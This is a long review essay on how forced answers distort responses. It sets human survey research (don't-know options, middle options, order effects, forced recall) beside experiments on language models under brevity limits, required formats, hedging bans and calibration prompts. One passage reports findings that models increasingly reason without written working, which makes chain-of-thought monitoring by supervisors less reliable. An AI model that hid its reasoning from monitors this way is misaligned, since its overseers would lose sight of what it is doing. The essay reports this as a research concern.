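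Offering a "don't know" option changed results more among people who know little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien asked five factual questions and separated respondents who got at most one right. Without "don't know", this group split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax, a shift of 10 points. The shift was 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on the infrastructure bill, while the answers of the best-informed group barely changed. On abortion and the infrastructure bill, the option also reversed which of the two groups appeared more supportive. Three other issues did not show the expected shift, and with so many comparisons, some of the individual figures may be due to chance. But the general pattern is what we should expect if forced answers come partly from guessing.

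Respondents who were offered "don't know" and still chose a side were also surer of their answers than respondents who weren't offered it, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. This makes sense if the least sure people choose "don't know" when they can, but satisficing gives no particular reason to expect it.

On factual questions, researchers can check whether people who say "don't know" actually know the answer. Robert Luskin and John Bullock did this in 2011, in two experimental surveys that discouraged some respondents from saying "don't know" to questions about politics. When people had to choose from a list, those who were discouraged gave many more right answers, but most of the increase came from lucky guesses. If 30% of people would have said "don't know" to a question with three options, guessing alone adds 10 percentage points to the share who get it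 right. When people had to answer in their own words, where lucky guesses are rare, the gain was real but small. Elkjær and Wlezien cite this study among several which suggest that people who say "don't know" mostly don't know the answer.

### What a neutral answer hides

A neutral option raises a different problem, because it is supposed to record a position. Offering one always increases the share of people who give a neutral answer. In two series of experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, the increase was 10 to 20 percentage points in one series and 15 to 49 in the other.

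Schuman and Presser found that people who chose a middle option when it was offered came from both sides in proportion to each side's size. If 60% favour a policy and 40% oppose it, and a fifth of each side moves to a new middle option, the result is 48% to 32%, which keeps the same ratio but leaves the policy without majority support. Two of three comparable experiments by Kalton and colleagues did not show this pattern, so researchers can't assume that leaving out the middle option preserves the balance of opinion.

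Split ballots also don't show why people choose the middle. They may be neutral, lean one way but want to save effort, or have no opinion. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes a survey that asked them directly. In 2008, interviewers in Britain asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweighed the dangers. Each question had five graded answers, with "neither… nor" in the middle. The interviewers then asked anyone who chose the middle whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or no real opinion.

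Most people who chose the middle answer had no opinion. After coders had sorted the people who gave some other reason, the share who meant "don't know" was 79% on the Commission, 84% on nanotechnology and 69% on modified food. Only 18%, 13% and 26% were genuinely neutral. The subjects were deliberately obscure, so the share who meant "don't know" would probably be lower for familiar ones. The follow-up question also offered only two specific explanations, and may have steered people towards one of them.

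People who chose the middle option when they meant "don't know" claimed more interest in politics or science than those who said "don't know" openly. If they were satisficing, or choosing the middle to save effort, we would expect the reverse, since interested people should be more willing to make an effort. The paper's explanation is that they felt they ought to have a view and chose the middle to save face. In a second survey, adding "don't know" to the printed card raised open "don't know" answers on the Commission by 7 points, but just as many people chose "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" as before.

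The confusion can also create false differences between groups. When the researchers counted every middle answer as halfway between satisfied and dissatisfied, men and people interested in politics appeared significantly more favourable to the Commission. When they moved the hidden "don't knows" out of the scale, neither difference remained significant, partly because fewer answers were left to analyse. The researchers still recommend a middle option, because without one the genuinely neutral minority must report a view they don't hold. They suggest a clearer label than "neither… nor", and a follow-up question where the budget allows.

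### Lists, statements and the order of options

A fixed list can change people's answers even when everyone has an opinion. Schuman and Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job, with and without a card listing five possibilities. With the card, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. Without it, 21.3% and 1.8% gave the nearest equivalent answers. Nearly 60% of the open answers were not on the list, including many about pleasant work or good conditions, yet only 1% of people who saw the card gave an answer that was not on it.

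The researchers then wrote a better list from the open answers. It still covered only 58% of what people said when they had no list, and people still chose the shared categories at different rates with and without it. The list also affected comparisons between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they had the card, but not when they answered freely. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately, and they did not conclude that open answers are always better.

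Asking people to agree or disagree with a statement introduces another bias, acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the statement says. Schuman and Presser gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group the reverse. 59.6% agreed with the first statement, while 43.2% disagreed with the second. The two shares would have been equal if only content mattered.

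The usual way to avoid too much agreement is to put both positions in the question and make people choose, as in "Are individuals or social conditions more to blame?" McClendon (1991), in *Acquiescence and Recency Response-Order Effects in Interview Surveys*, tested this method by telephone, with questions about lawyers, self-esteem and anomia (a sense that society has lost its rules). Agree-disagree questions produced too much agreement, but when people had to choose between two positions, they tended to favour the one they heard last, often on the same subjects. McClendon warns that forced choice may often replace one response effect with another, and found little sign that a "don't know" filter reduced either effect. *GYROval* repeats the warning in its discussion of value tests for language models.

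*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* pools 548 telephone experiments by the polling company Gallup. Order effects mostly favoured the second of two options. They were most common when the question or its answers were hard to follow, especially among the least educated, and when many other questions had come before. The study's explanation is that respondents who start to think about the first option have to stop when the interviewer reads out the second. The second option is then easier to remember and is the one they thought about last. Satisficers, who settle for the first acceptable answer they consider, choose it if it seems acceptable.

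The effect of option order varies in size and direction. Kalton and Schuman report experiments with four simple spoken questions in which the first option gained about 2 points, and they note a similarly slight advantage in print. Young children favor the second option more consistently. In *Recency tendency*, Mehrani and Peterson (2015) showed three- to five-year-olds a short animation and asked them two-option questions about it. The children tended to choose the second option, though older children did so less. Researchers can reverse the order for half the respondents so that the bias roughly cancels in the total, but this doesn't correct any one person's answer.

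### When forcing draws out better answers

Some forced formats make people think harder. In a 2006 paper, Jolene Smyth, Don Dillman and colleagues compared asking people to tick all the items on a list that applied to them with requiring a separate "yes" or "no" for each item. In all 16 comparisons, people endorsed more items when they had to answer each one, and they took longer.

The researchers found little evidence that the extra endorsements came from acquiescence. They suggest that people with a tick-all list stop once they feel they have ticked enough, so an empty box may mean "no", "not sure" or "didn't read that far". Requiring an answer to each item removes the third possibility. The researchers' arguments for this format, which makes people consider each item without choosing between them, don't extend to questions that make people pick one item and reject the others.

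Forced-choice personality tests make people choose between statements to limit flattering self-description. On a rating scale, a job applicant can strongly agree both that they keep their promises and that they make friends easily. On a forced-choice test, they must pick which of the two describes them better. If both sound equally attractive, wanting to make a good impression gives them no reason to prefer either. This can reduce faking, although applicants may still guess which quality the employer wants.

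Forced-choice personality tests produce scores that are hard to compare between people. Suppose one person is very reliable and almost as sociable, and another is rather unreliable and even less sociable. Both will say that keeping promises describes them better than being sociable, and the test will score them the same, because it measures the order of traits within each person and not their level.

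Psychologists call such scores ipsative. If each choice gives one point to one of k traits, everyone's points add up to the same total, so a gain on one trait must be a loss on another. The variance of a constant total is zero. If the trait scores all have variance σ² and the average covariance between two of them is c, then

kσ² + k(k − 1)c = 0, so c/σ² = −1/(k − 1)

With k traits, the average correlation between trait scores must therefore be −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for five traits, even if the traits are unrelated in the people who take the test. Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares showed in 2011 that a statistical model of how people compare the statements can recover more comparable scores if the test has a suitable mix of pairs.

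### Free and forced recall

Memory research gives the clearest account of what forcing does to answers that can be right or wrong. Laboratory studies had traditionally counted how much people remembered. In a courtroom it matters more how much of a witness's testimony is true. In the 1990s the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith separated the two measures:

quantity = right answers / questions asked

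accuracy = right answers / answers given

In an invented example, a witness who may say "I don't know" answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right. Quantity (the share of all questions answered correctly) is 48%, and accuracy (the share of given answers that are correct) is 80%. If the questioner then requires answers to the other 40 and the witness gets 8 right, quantity rises to 56% and accuracy falls to 56%. The two measures become equal because the witness has now answered every question. A test that requires an answer to every question therefore can't show whether a witness knows when to stay silent.

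Researchers had often compared free recall, in which people answer in their own words and may leave things out, with multiple-choice tests that require an answer to every question. These tests differ both in format and in whether people can decline to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith varied the two separately. When people could decline, their answers were about equally accurate in both formats, so free recall had been more accurate mainly because it let people decline.

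In later experiments, people answered every question and rated their confidence. They then went through the questions again, but this time they could skip any of them, and were paid for right answers and penalized for wrong ones. They mostly gave the answers they were confident in and withheld the rest. When the penalty was larger, they answered only when they were more confident, so a larger share of their answers was right but they got fewer right in total. This is close to the threshold rule, under which answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above a threshold t.

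Letting people skip questions improves accuracy only to the extent that their confidence tracks whether they are right. Koriat and Goldsmith also used misleading questions, on which people felt sure of wrong answers. On those questions, people chose poorly which answers to withhold, and the option to skip improved accuracy much less.

### Human causes and possible counterparts

Whether we should expect a survey effect in a language model depends on what causes it in people. A model doesn't get tired or face an interviewer who might embarrass it, but its training or the text of the question could still produce the same pattern. The last column of the table gives hypotheses for experiments to test.

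| Finding in people | Proposed human mechanism | Plausible counterpart in a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Many give opinions on obscure or invented laws | Pressure to answer, and guessing what the law is about | Yes: training may reward answering, and a law's name suggests a meaning |
| Answers change between interviews | No opinion, a vague question or mixed considerations | Yes: if "yes" and "no" are about equally probable, repeated draws will differ |
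| People with opinions choose "don't know", especially late in a survey | Saving effort, and fatigue | Partly: models don't tire, but training may favour cautious replies, and earlier questions can influence later answers |
| "Neither… nor" conceals "don't know" | Wish to look informed | Partly: training that favours balanced replies could have the same result without embarrassment |
| People agree with opposite statements | Satisficing, and little knowledge of the subject | Yes: human raters may reward agreement |
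| Listeners favour the last option | The second option interrupts thought about the first and is easier to remember | Not directly: the model receives the whole question before answering, so a preference for a position would need another cause |
| A list changes which answers are common | The list suggests some answers and leaves out others | Yes: the options are part of the text that determines the next token |
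| Separate yes-or-no items draw more endorsements than a tick-all list | More thought about each item | Partly: separate questions allow more computation per item |
| Choosing between attractive statements limits self-flattery | No way to claim both | Yes, if training has taught flattering self-descriptions |
| Forced-choice scores are hard to compare between people | None: the scoring fixes the total | Yes: the arithmetic is the same for any respondent |
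| Freedom to decline raises accuracy and lowers the number of right answers | People judge their own confidence and withhold doubtful answers | Yes, if the model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on the estimate |

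## Experiments on short answers, accuracy and reasoning

Unlike most survey questions, factual questions and maths problems have right answers, so researchers can ask a model the same question in two forms and compare its accuracy. If accuracy falls from one form to the other, the change of form has made the answers worse, as long as the grading treats long and short replies alike.

### Brief replies to false questions

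Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested whether 17 models repeat misinformation more often when they have to be brief. The researchers, who work at the testing company Giskard, turned stories from satirical sites such as The Onion into serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, wins the elections. A model fails if it accepts the premise, for example by naming Italy and describing a secret agreement. It passes if it says that there is no such plan, that it knows of none, or that the question is satirical. Other questions are sensible but have a joke answer in the story, such as yoga being the second most common cause of death in the US. A model passes these if it gives any other reply. The score therefore measures resistance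 to misinformation, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

Each model received about 430 prompts with neutral instructions or none, and about 446 that asked for a concise answer or one "in a few words". Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, by up to 20%. The other six showed no significant difference, but chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 7 percentage points in samples this size, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

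A separate test varied how confidently the user stated a false claim. All three Claude models performed about the same when the user sounded sure, but worse when told to be brief. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern. Brevity therefore doesn't seem to work by strengthening a general tendency to agree with the user.

Three language models graded the replies by majority vote, and their grades may be biased because such judges tend to prefer longer answers. Le Jeune and colleagues checked 50 verdicts from each condition by hand and found three errors in each, so judge bias is unlikely to have caused a 20% drop. But with samples this small, the judges' error rates could have differed by as much as 9 points between conditions without the check revealing it, so bias might account for some of the smaller drops.

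Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, argues that brevity matters because a proper rebuttal has to acknowledge the false premise, explain the error and give the correct information, and a short reply has no room for all this. A model that must be brief then has to choose between inventing a short answer and seeming unhelpful. The experiment did not test this interpretation, which probably overstates the lack of room, since "There is no such plan" is only five words long and would have passed.

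A more modest explanation is that the instruction changes which replies seem to fit. The question asks for a country, so the shortest reply that fits is a country's name. Asking for a few words makes that kind of reply more likely and a correction less likely, even when a correction would be short enough. An experiment could test this by telling models that "false premise" is an acceptable short answer, since survey respondents gave far fewer opinions on obscure laws when the question offered "no opinion". If the drop disappeared, lack of room would not be the cause.

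A one-word limit can also hide how a model has interpreted the question. When a user asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to answer in one word whether Barack Obama was still serving as president in December, it put nearly all its probability on "Yes". Most people would take "December" to mean last December, but the answer is true of any December from 2009 to 2016. The model also gave "Enslaved" as the social status of the Black population of Alabama "in June". When allowed a full sentence on the Alabama question, it usually specified the period its answer referred to. These examples are few and informal, and the longer replies could still mislead, but the examples show why a "yes" that looks wrong need not express a false belief about the world.

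### A case where brevity helped

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports what looks like the opposite result. Hakim gave 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks to 31 models and picked out the 115 on which small models (those with fewer parameters, the values that training adjusts) did better than large ones. Hakim then retested four large and three small models on these problems under different instructions. With no length limit, the large models got 40.2% right and the small ones 84.4%. When the instructions limited replies to 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension, the large models' score rose by 26.3 points to 66.5%, while the small models' score fell by 3.1 points.

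Hakim's explanation is that large models overthink easy problems, and that every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Errors could plausibly accumulate this way. If each step is right 98% of the time, ten steps are all right 82% of the time, and twenty only 67%. But this can't be the full explanation, because the large models wrote slightly fewer distinct steps than the small ones (9.1 against 10.5), although they used more words.

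The way Hakim chose the problems creates a larger difficulty, known as regression to the mean. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems with each of two prompts, and 10 of its 20 failures are the same under both. If we take the 20 problems it failed with the first prompt and try the second, it will solve 10 of them. Accuracy on those problems rises from 0 to 50%, although neither prompt is better. Hakim's 115 problems are ones on which large models had done badly and small models well, so almost any change of prompt should help the large models and hurt the small ones a little. The selection alone would therefore produce some of the asymmetry that Hakim treats as evidence that overthinking is specific to large models.

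*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how much of Hakim's 26 points regression to the mean could explain. It compared the same models' answers in free text and in formats such as JSON, which puts data into labelled fields. Asking for a format turned 24% of the right answers wrong, yet overall accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%, so over a quarter of the wrong answers must have become right. If we apply those rates to models that start at 40.2%, accuracy rises by about 7 points, even though the change of format makes answers worse overall. The models and problems differ, so the figure is only indicative, but it suggests that regression to the mean explains part of the 26 points and probably not all of them.

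Even at face value, the gain from brevity is small across the whole set of problems. An extra 26.3% of 115 problems is about 30 problems, or 2 points on all 1,485. A loss of 2.2 points on the other 1,370 would cancel it, and Hakim did not test brevity on those. The claim that brevity reverses the ranking of large and small models depends on two benchmarks that supplied only 13 and 11 of the 115 problems. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they overthought more, and therefore calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. Two of the four large models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the study's 70-billion threshold.

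Two further results limit what we can conclude from the experiment about one-word answers. When told to give only the final answer, both groups of models were less accurate than when told to reply briefly. Hakim concludes that some reasoning helps. The large models also followed this third instruction poorly, since their median reply was still 57 tokens, compared with 78 for brief replies and 197 without a limit. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models, which went from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that understanding a passage requires connecting several sentences, and that the words a model uses to do so are useful.

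The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. A school textbook maths problem has a definite answer, and 50 words leave room for the working that matters, whereas a question based on satire has no answer of the kind requested. Hakim also suspects that people who rate replies during training reward thoroughness, which would make a model's unrestricted replies longer than necessary. This is another reason not to treat those replies as a neutral baseline.

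### Committing to an answer too early

A limit on length does most harm when it makes the model answer before it has reasoned through the question. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a number is prime. Nobody told the models to be brief, but they usually began with "yes" or "no". When that answer was wrong, they justified it with false claims, for example by listing factors that the number doesn't have.

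The models often recognised these claims as false when shown them separately. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. So the model gave false factors to justify the "no" it had already written, not because it had a settled mistaken belief about arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing because one error leads to more. It is a clear case of distortion by the standard of agreement between independent ways of asking.

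Answering before reasoning is risky because a model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. A single "yes" may not allow enough computation for a problem that needs many sequential steps. If the model writes out its working first, each token adds a round of computation that can build on earlier results. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that, without reasoning tokens, a model whose output must come from a finite set can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle.

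An early verdict should therefore do more harm on some questions than on others. A model can recall that Paris is the capital of France, so a one-word answer may report what it would say in any other form. But it has to work out whether 9,677 is prime. If it must answer at once, it may have no belief yet, so its "no" is better described as a guess. Contested questions about policy or ethics often resemble the prime number question more than the capital question, because a considered answer depends on weighing several facts.

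### Answers for machines to read

Researchers who question models thousands of times usually want answers that a program can sort. In 2024, Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues reported that asking for formats like JSON lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats lowered it more. The software that enforces a schema seemed the likely cause, because it blocks certain tokens and so changes what the model writes.

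Lee and colleagues tested that explanation by separating the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. In some tests, the prompt asked for a format but the model could ignore it. In others, software also blocked any other output. The researchers gave ten models competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and compared four formats with free text. Every schema put a reasoning field before the answer field, so no format required the model to answer first.

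In the six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, requesting a format without enforcing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format with software lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 showed it with the request alone. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but had little effect on accuracy. A researcher who asks for JSON without enforcing it therefore avoids only a small part of the loss.

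Requiring a format seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In 71% of cases the formatted reply was shorter than the free one, typically by well over a hundred tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, whether the reply got shorter or longer. Better instructions did not help much, but letting the model reason first did. When the model answered freely and then put its answer into the required format in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. Adding a hidden reasoning stage before the formatted reply helped more on average but less reliably, with 43 improvements and 11 losses.

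Among commercial models, by contrast, GPT-5 nano lost about 5 points when asked for a format, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on average and sometimes gained. On logic puzzles, a template can apparently help a model keep track of the constraints. But GPT-5.4 nano did lose accuracy when software forced it into formats other than JSON. With enforced XML, its accuracy in maths fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Anyone looking only at the scores would have concluded that the model was bad at maths. Lee and colleagues think it had learned structured output mainly from JSON.

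Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a required format lowers accuracy depends on how close the task is to the model's limits. On easy school maths, format made no significant difference to the accuracy of any of four models. The table gives results for 100 hard competition problems. "Detailed JSON" means a long schema with fields for known values, approach, steps and checks.

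| Model | Free reasoning | JSON, answer only | JSON, one reasoning field | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.0% (later reruns: 60% and 63%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 36.3% |

With the two simplest schemas, GPT-4o solved 17% of the problems when it had only an answer field and 58.7%, about as many as in free text, when it also had a reasoning field. The other three models did much better than GPT-4o with the answer-only schema. Only the instructions restricted their output, so they may have written their working outside the JSON.

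Detailed JSON also requires much longer instructions, so Fan tried asking for the same information in ordinary prose. In those runs, Haiku's accuracy was 88.7% with free reasoning, 80.7% with the prose instructions and 52.5% with JSON. The longer instructions therefore explain some of the fall, but not most of it. Much of the rest came from the test's limit of 2,048 tokens, which Haiku reached on 49% of its JSON replies. With four times the limit, its accuracy recovered to 84%. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so something else was lowering its accuracy.

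The worst result in Fan's experiments came from function calling, in which a model's output is a set of inputs for another program. When GPT-4o mini had to submit its answer as a function call, it solved 10% of the hard problems, compared with 60% in free text, even though its knowledge of mathematics was the same. It wrote only the inputs, with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, it made one in only 8 of 100 cases and solved 57%.

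Fan disputes Lee and colleagues' finding that recent commercial models lose little accuracy when they have to use JSON, arguing that the tasks were too easy for them. The evidence for this is weak. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, when it had to use JSON. But it solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. Some of Lee and colleagues' tasks were also hard. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 60% of their science questions right in free text, and it did no worse in JSON. The complexity of the schema and the token limit may better explain why Haiku lost so much accuracy in Fan's test.

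The reruns of Claude Sonnet 4.6 make it hard to state a general rule. Fan attributes the different results to a change in how the provider served the model, because its scores in the other formats stayed stable. If that is right, whether a format does harm can change from one month to the next under the same model name. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Researchers who need structured answers would do best to check the effect on their own questions by also running a sample in free text.

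### Does the cost survive in newer models?

Most of these experiments switched hidden reasoning off or used models that lacked it. When a model reasons before it replies, a request for one word limits only the visible reply, which should remove much of the harm of committing to an answer early. When Fan turned on extended thinking for Claude Opus 4.7, its accuracy when answering in JSON rose from 91.0% to 94.7%, although the difference is too small to be conclusive.

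Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies this because supervisors often rely on written reasoning to see what a model is doing, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that such supervision is becoming less reliable. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. (These times measure how hard the problems are for people, and not how long the model takes.)

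Checking whether a four-digit number is prime takes a good student a few minutes, so a model like GPT-6 Astra could plausibly give the right answer in its first word. Answering immediately now reduces accuracy on a narrower range of questions than it used to, and that range will probably keep shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to improvements in how well base models predict text and to some changes in architecture. Immediate answers should still be less accurate on harder questions and from small open-weight models, which researchers often use because they are cheap and allow access to token probabilities.

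Berenstein (2025) reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that reasoning models were better than others at rejecting a false claim when the user stated it openly, but had no significant advantage when the question took the claim for granted. Berenstein gives no results for brief replies, so we don't know whether asking for brevity still makes reasoning models worse at rejecting false claims.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will interpret a question as the user meant it, either. A Gemini model with visible reasoning was asked whether any mammoths were still alive "in December". It reasoned at some length, identified the month as ambiguous, interpreted the question as whether mammoths had ever lived through a December, and replied "Yes." It defended this reading when the user first challenged it, and never considered that the user might mean last December.

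## Experiments on hedging, "I don't know" and calibration

Telling a model not to hedge might only remove the word "probably" from its answer. The restriction matters more if it also changes the answer, or if accuracy falls and the model's stated confidence doesn't fall with it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports a clear case of overconfidence in a small model. With a rigid answer format, the model's stated confidence averaged 84.0%, but 57.2% of its answers were right. With room to reason, its stated confidence was about 90%, and 95.8% of its answers were right.

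The questions were easy: each came with a panel of market, sports or weather data and asked about something in the panel, such as whether a price indicator was above 42.6. Half the answers were "yes" and half "no", so guessing would have scored 50%. The rigid prompt asked only for a decision and a probability, and the model wrote no reasoning in any of its 288 replies. The other prompt included a space for reasoning, which the model used all 288 times. The lower accuracy under the rigid prompt fits the earlier finding that answering before reasoning does harm. Stated confidence fell by only about 6 points, even though accuracy fell by almost 39.

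The confidence figures are weak evidence of what the model believes. Aggarwal trained the model on examples containing only two probabilities, 90 for "yes" and 10 for "no", so the 84% probably reflects those examples more than any graded estimate. The rigid prompt also offered a web search as a third option, so the two prompts differed in more than how much room they gave the model to reason.

The result probably doesn't extend to large models. The trained model had 3 billion parameters, and its behaviour varied between training runs. Twelve of the most capable models available answered the same kind of question almost perfectly, although their prompt also offered the web search.

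The frontier models showed a different gap, between their willingness to take a side and their confidence in it. Aggarwal asked them whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. They could answer, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Given only the question, they answered 6.5% of the time. With a full panel of technical indicators, they answered 54.0% of the time, yet their stated probabilities barely moved. Even with the panel, they gave an answer with a probability at least 15 points away from 50% only 7.5% of the time. In a related test, they answered almost as often with invented indicators as with real ones. Someone who saw only "higher" or "lower" would think the panel had made the models confident, when it had mostly made them more willing to answer.

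### What a ban on hedging would remove

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts the linguist George Lakoff's 1973 argument that belonging to a category is a matter of degree and that hedges can make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. A ban on hedging hides doubts, as when "probably" is removed from "this mushroom is probably edible", and also changes claims, as when "technically" is removed from "a tomato is technically a fruit".

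How much readers lose when hedges are removed depends on how well the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. Sadi and colleagues measured this by asking five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one with the key reference missing ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Two raters coded the wording of the replies. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

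The researchers summarise the separation with a measure called AUROC. Suppose we pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the wrong one is worded less confidently, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the wording is useless and 1 means that it separates the answers perfectly. If we distinguish only hedged from unhedged answers,

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2 ≈ 0.57

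The researchers also separated plain statements from emphatic ones ("definitely"), which gives 0.56.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A reader who knew both rates would have an expected Brier loss of about 0.239, compared with 0.247 for a reader who knew only the overall error rate. Banning hedging would have raised the first reader's loss by only about 0.008, because the hedges carried so little information.

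These models may have hedged less than usual because the prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. Hedging is also hard to code. The two raters agreed only moderately at first and scored the wording again after rereading the definitions.

Hedges can be much more informative when they are based on estimated probabilities rather than the model's habits. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a system that prompts a model six times for facts relevant to a question and counts how often it repeats each one. A small trained network turns these counts and other signals into a probability for each fact, and the system passes a hedge of matching strength to the model that writes the answer. With a Qwen model, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 41.7% and then 28.3% as the hedges grew stronger. Banning hedges would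 remove a useful warning from these answers. But the system supplied the hedge levels, so the result doesn't show that models hedge this well unaided. Also, 67% of the Qwen answers contained no hedge word.

Even these hedges don't match the system's credence exactly. The reward for stating a useful fact that is true is twice the penalty for stating one that is false, so the best policy is to double the odds. A useful fact with a probability of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) gets the wording for a probability of 0.67 (odds of 2 to 1).

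Models have difficulty choosing the right word for a probability even when they don't have to estimate it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the output of a simulated forecast and asked them to describe it with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A second list of phrases described how uncertain the forecast was. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases did not reliably become stronger as the numbers rose, especially on the uncertainty list. Giving them the correct summary figures did not solve the problem. Six of the nine models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though the set also included GPT-5.4. All of them had to choose from a fixed list, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done in their own words.

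Hedges affect whether readers accept a model's statements. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 59% of a model's wrong statements when they were unhedged. When the researchers hedged every wrong statement and no correct ones, acceptance of the wrong statements fell to 34%, with no significant effect on correct statements. The model's own hedges, 69% of which fell on real errors, worked less well. Acceptance of the errors they marked fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance, while acceptance of the correct statements they marked fell from 87% to 49%. Removing well-placed hedges would therefore lead readers to accept more errors, but removing badly placed ones could make them trust correct answers more.

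### Telling a model how sure to sound

In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), Kaitlyn Zhou, Dan Jurafsky and Tatsunori Hashimoto added phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's" to questions for GPT-3 and similar models. Accuracy was about 7% lower with phrases that expressed high certainty than with phrases that expressed low certainty. These models are now obsolete and mostly continued text instead of following instructions, so the experiment shows only that expressions of certainty could change the content of such models' answers as well as the tone.

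*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and hedged prompts on the same questions, using five open models and three question sets. The direct prompt asked for a short, natural answer, and the hedged prompt also told the model to express its uncertainty. Three of the five models estimated how confident each reply sounded. The researchers compared these estimates with accuracy using expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. For example, if replies that sound 80% sure are right 60% of the time, the gap is 20 points.

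Telling models to hedge improved calibration only slightly and unevenly. The researchers got much better results by measuring doubt first and then choosing the words. In the most successful version, they sampled 20 replies to each question and calculated what share agreed in meaning. They adjusted that share using questions with known answers, then had a model rewrite the reply with hedges to match. The variation among replies therefore contained information about the models' doubt that mostly went unexpressed when they were asked to hedge. This suggests that a direct prompt that doesn't ask for hedges loses less than it seems to, at least in these models. But the direct prompt did not forbid hedging, so the comparison shows the effect of asking for hedges, not of banning them.

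An experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, comes closer to a ban. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the model maths problems under two prompts. One praised caution and rewarded hedging when unsure, while the other praised confident, concise answers. The model hedged 12.5% to 16.7% of its answers under the first prompt and 4.2% under the second. Confident wrong answers rose from 4 to 8.

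Praise for confidence may have changed the answers too. With reasoning set to high, the model got 79.2% right when the prompt praised caution and 66.7% when it praised confidence. At medium, it got 62.5% right with both. But each figure comes from 24 runs, so the 12.5-point difference is only three answers and could easily be chance. The model also wrote about 550 more characters of hidden reasoning when the prompt praised caution, so any real gain might come from longer reasoning rather than permission to hedge. There was no neutral prompt, so we can't tell whether praise for confidence lowered accuracy or praise for caution raised it.

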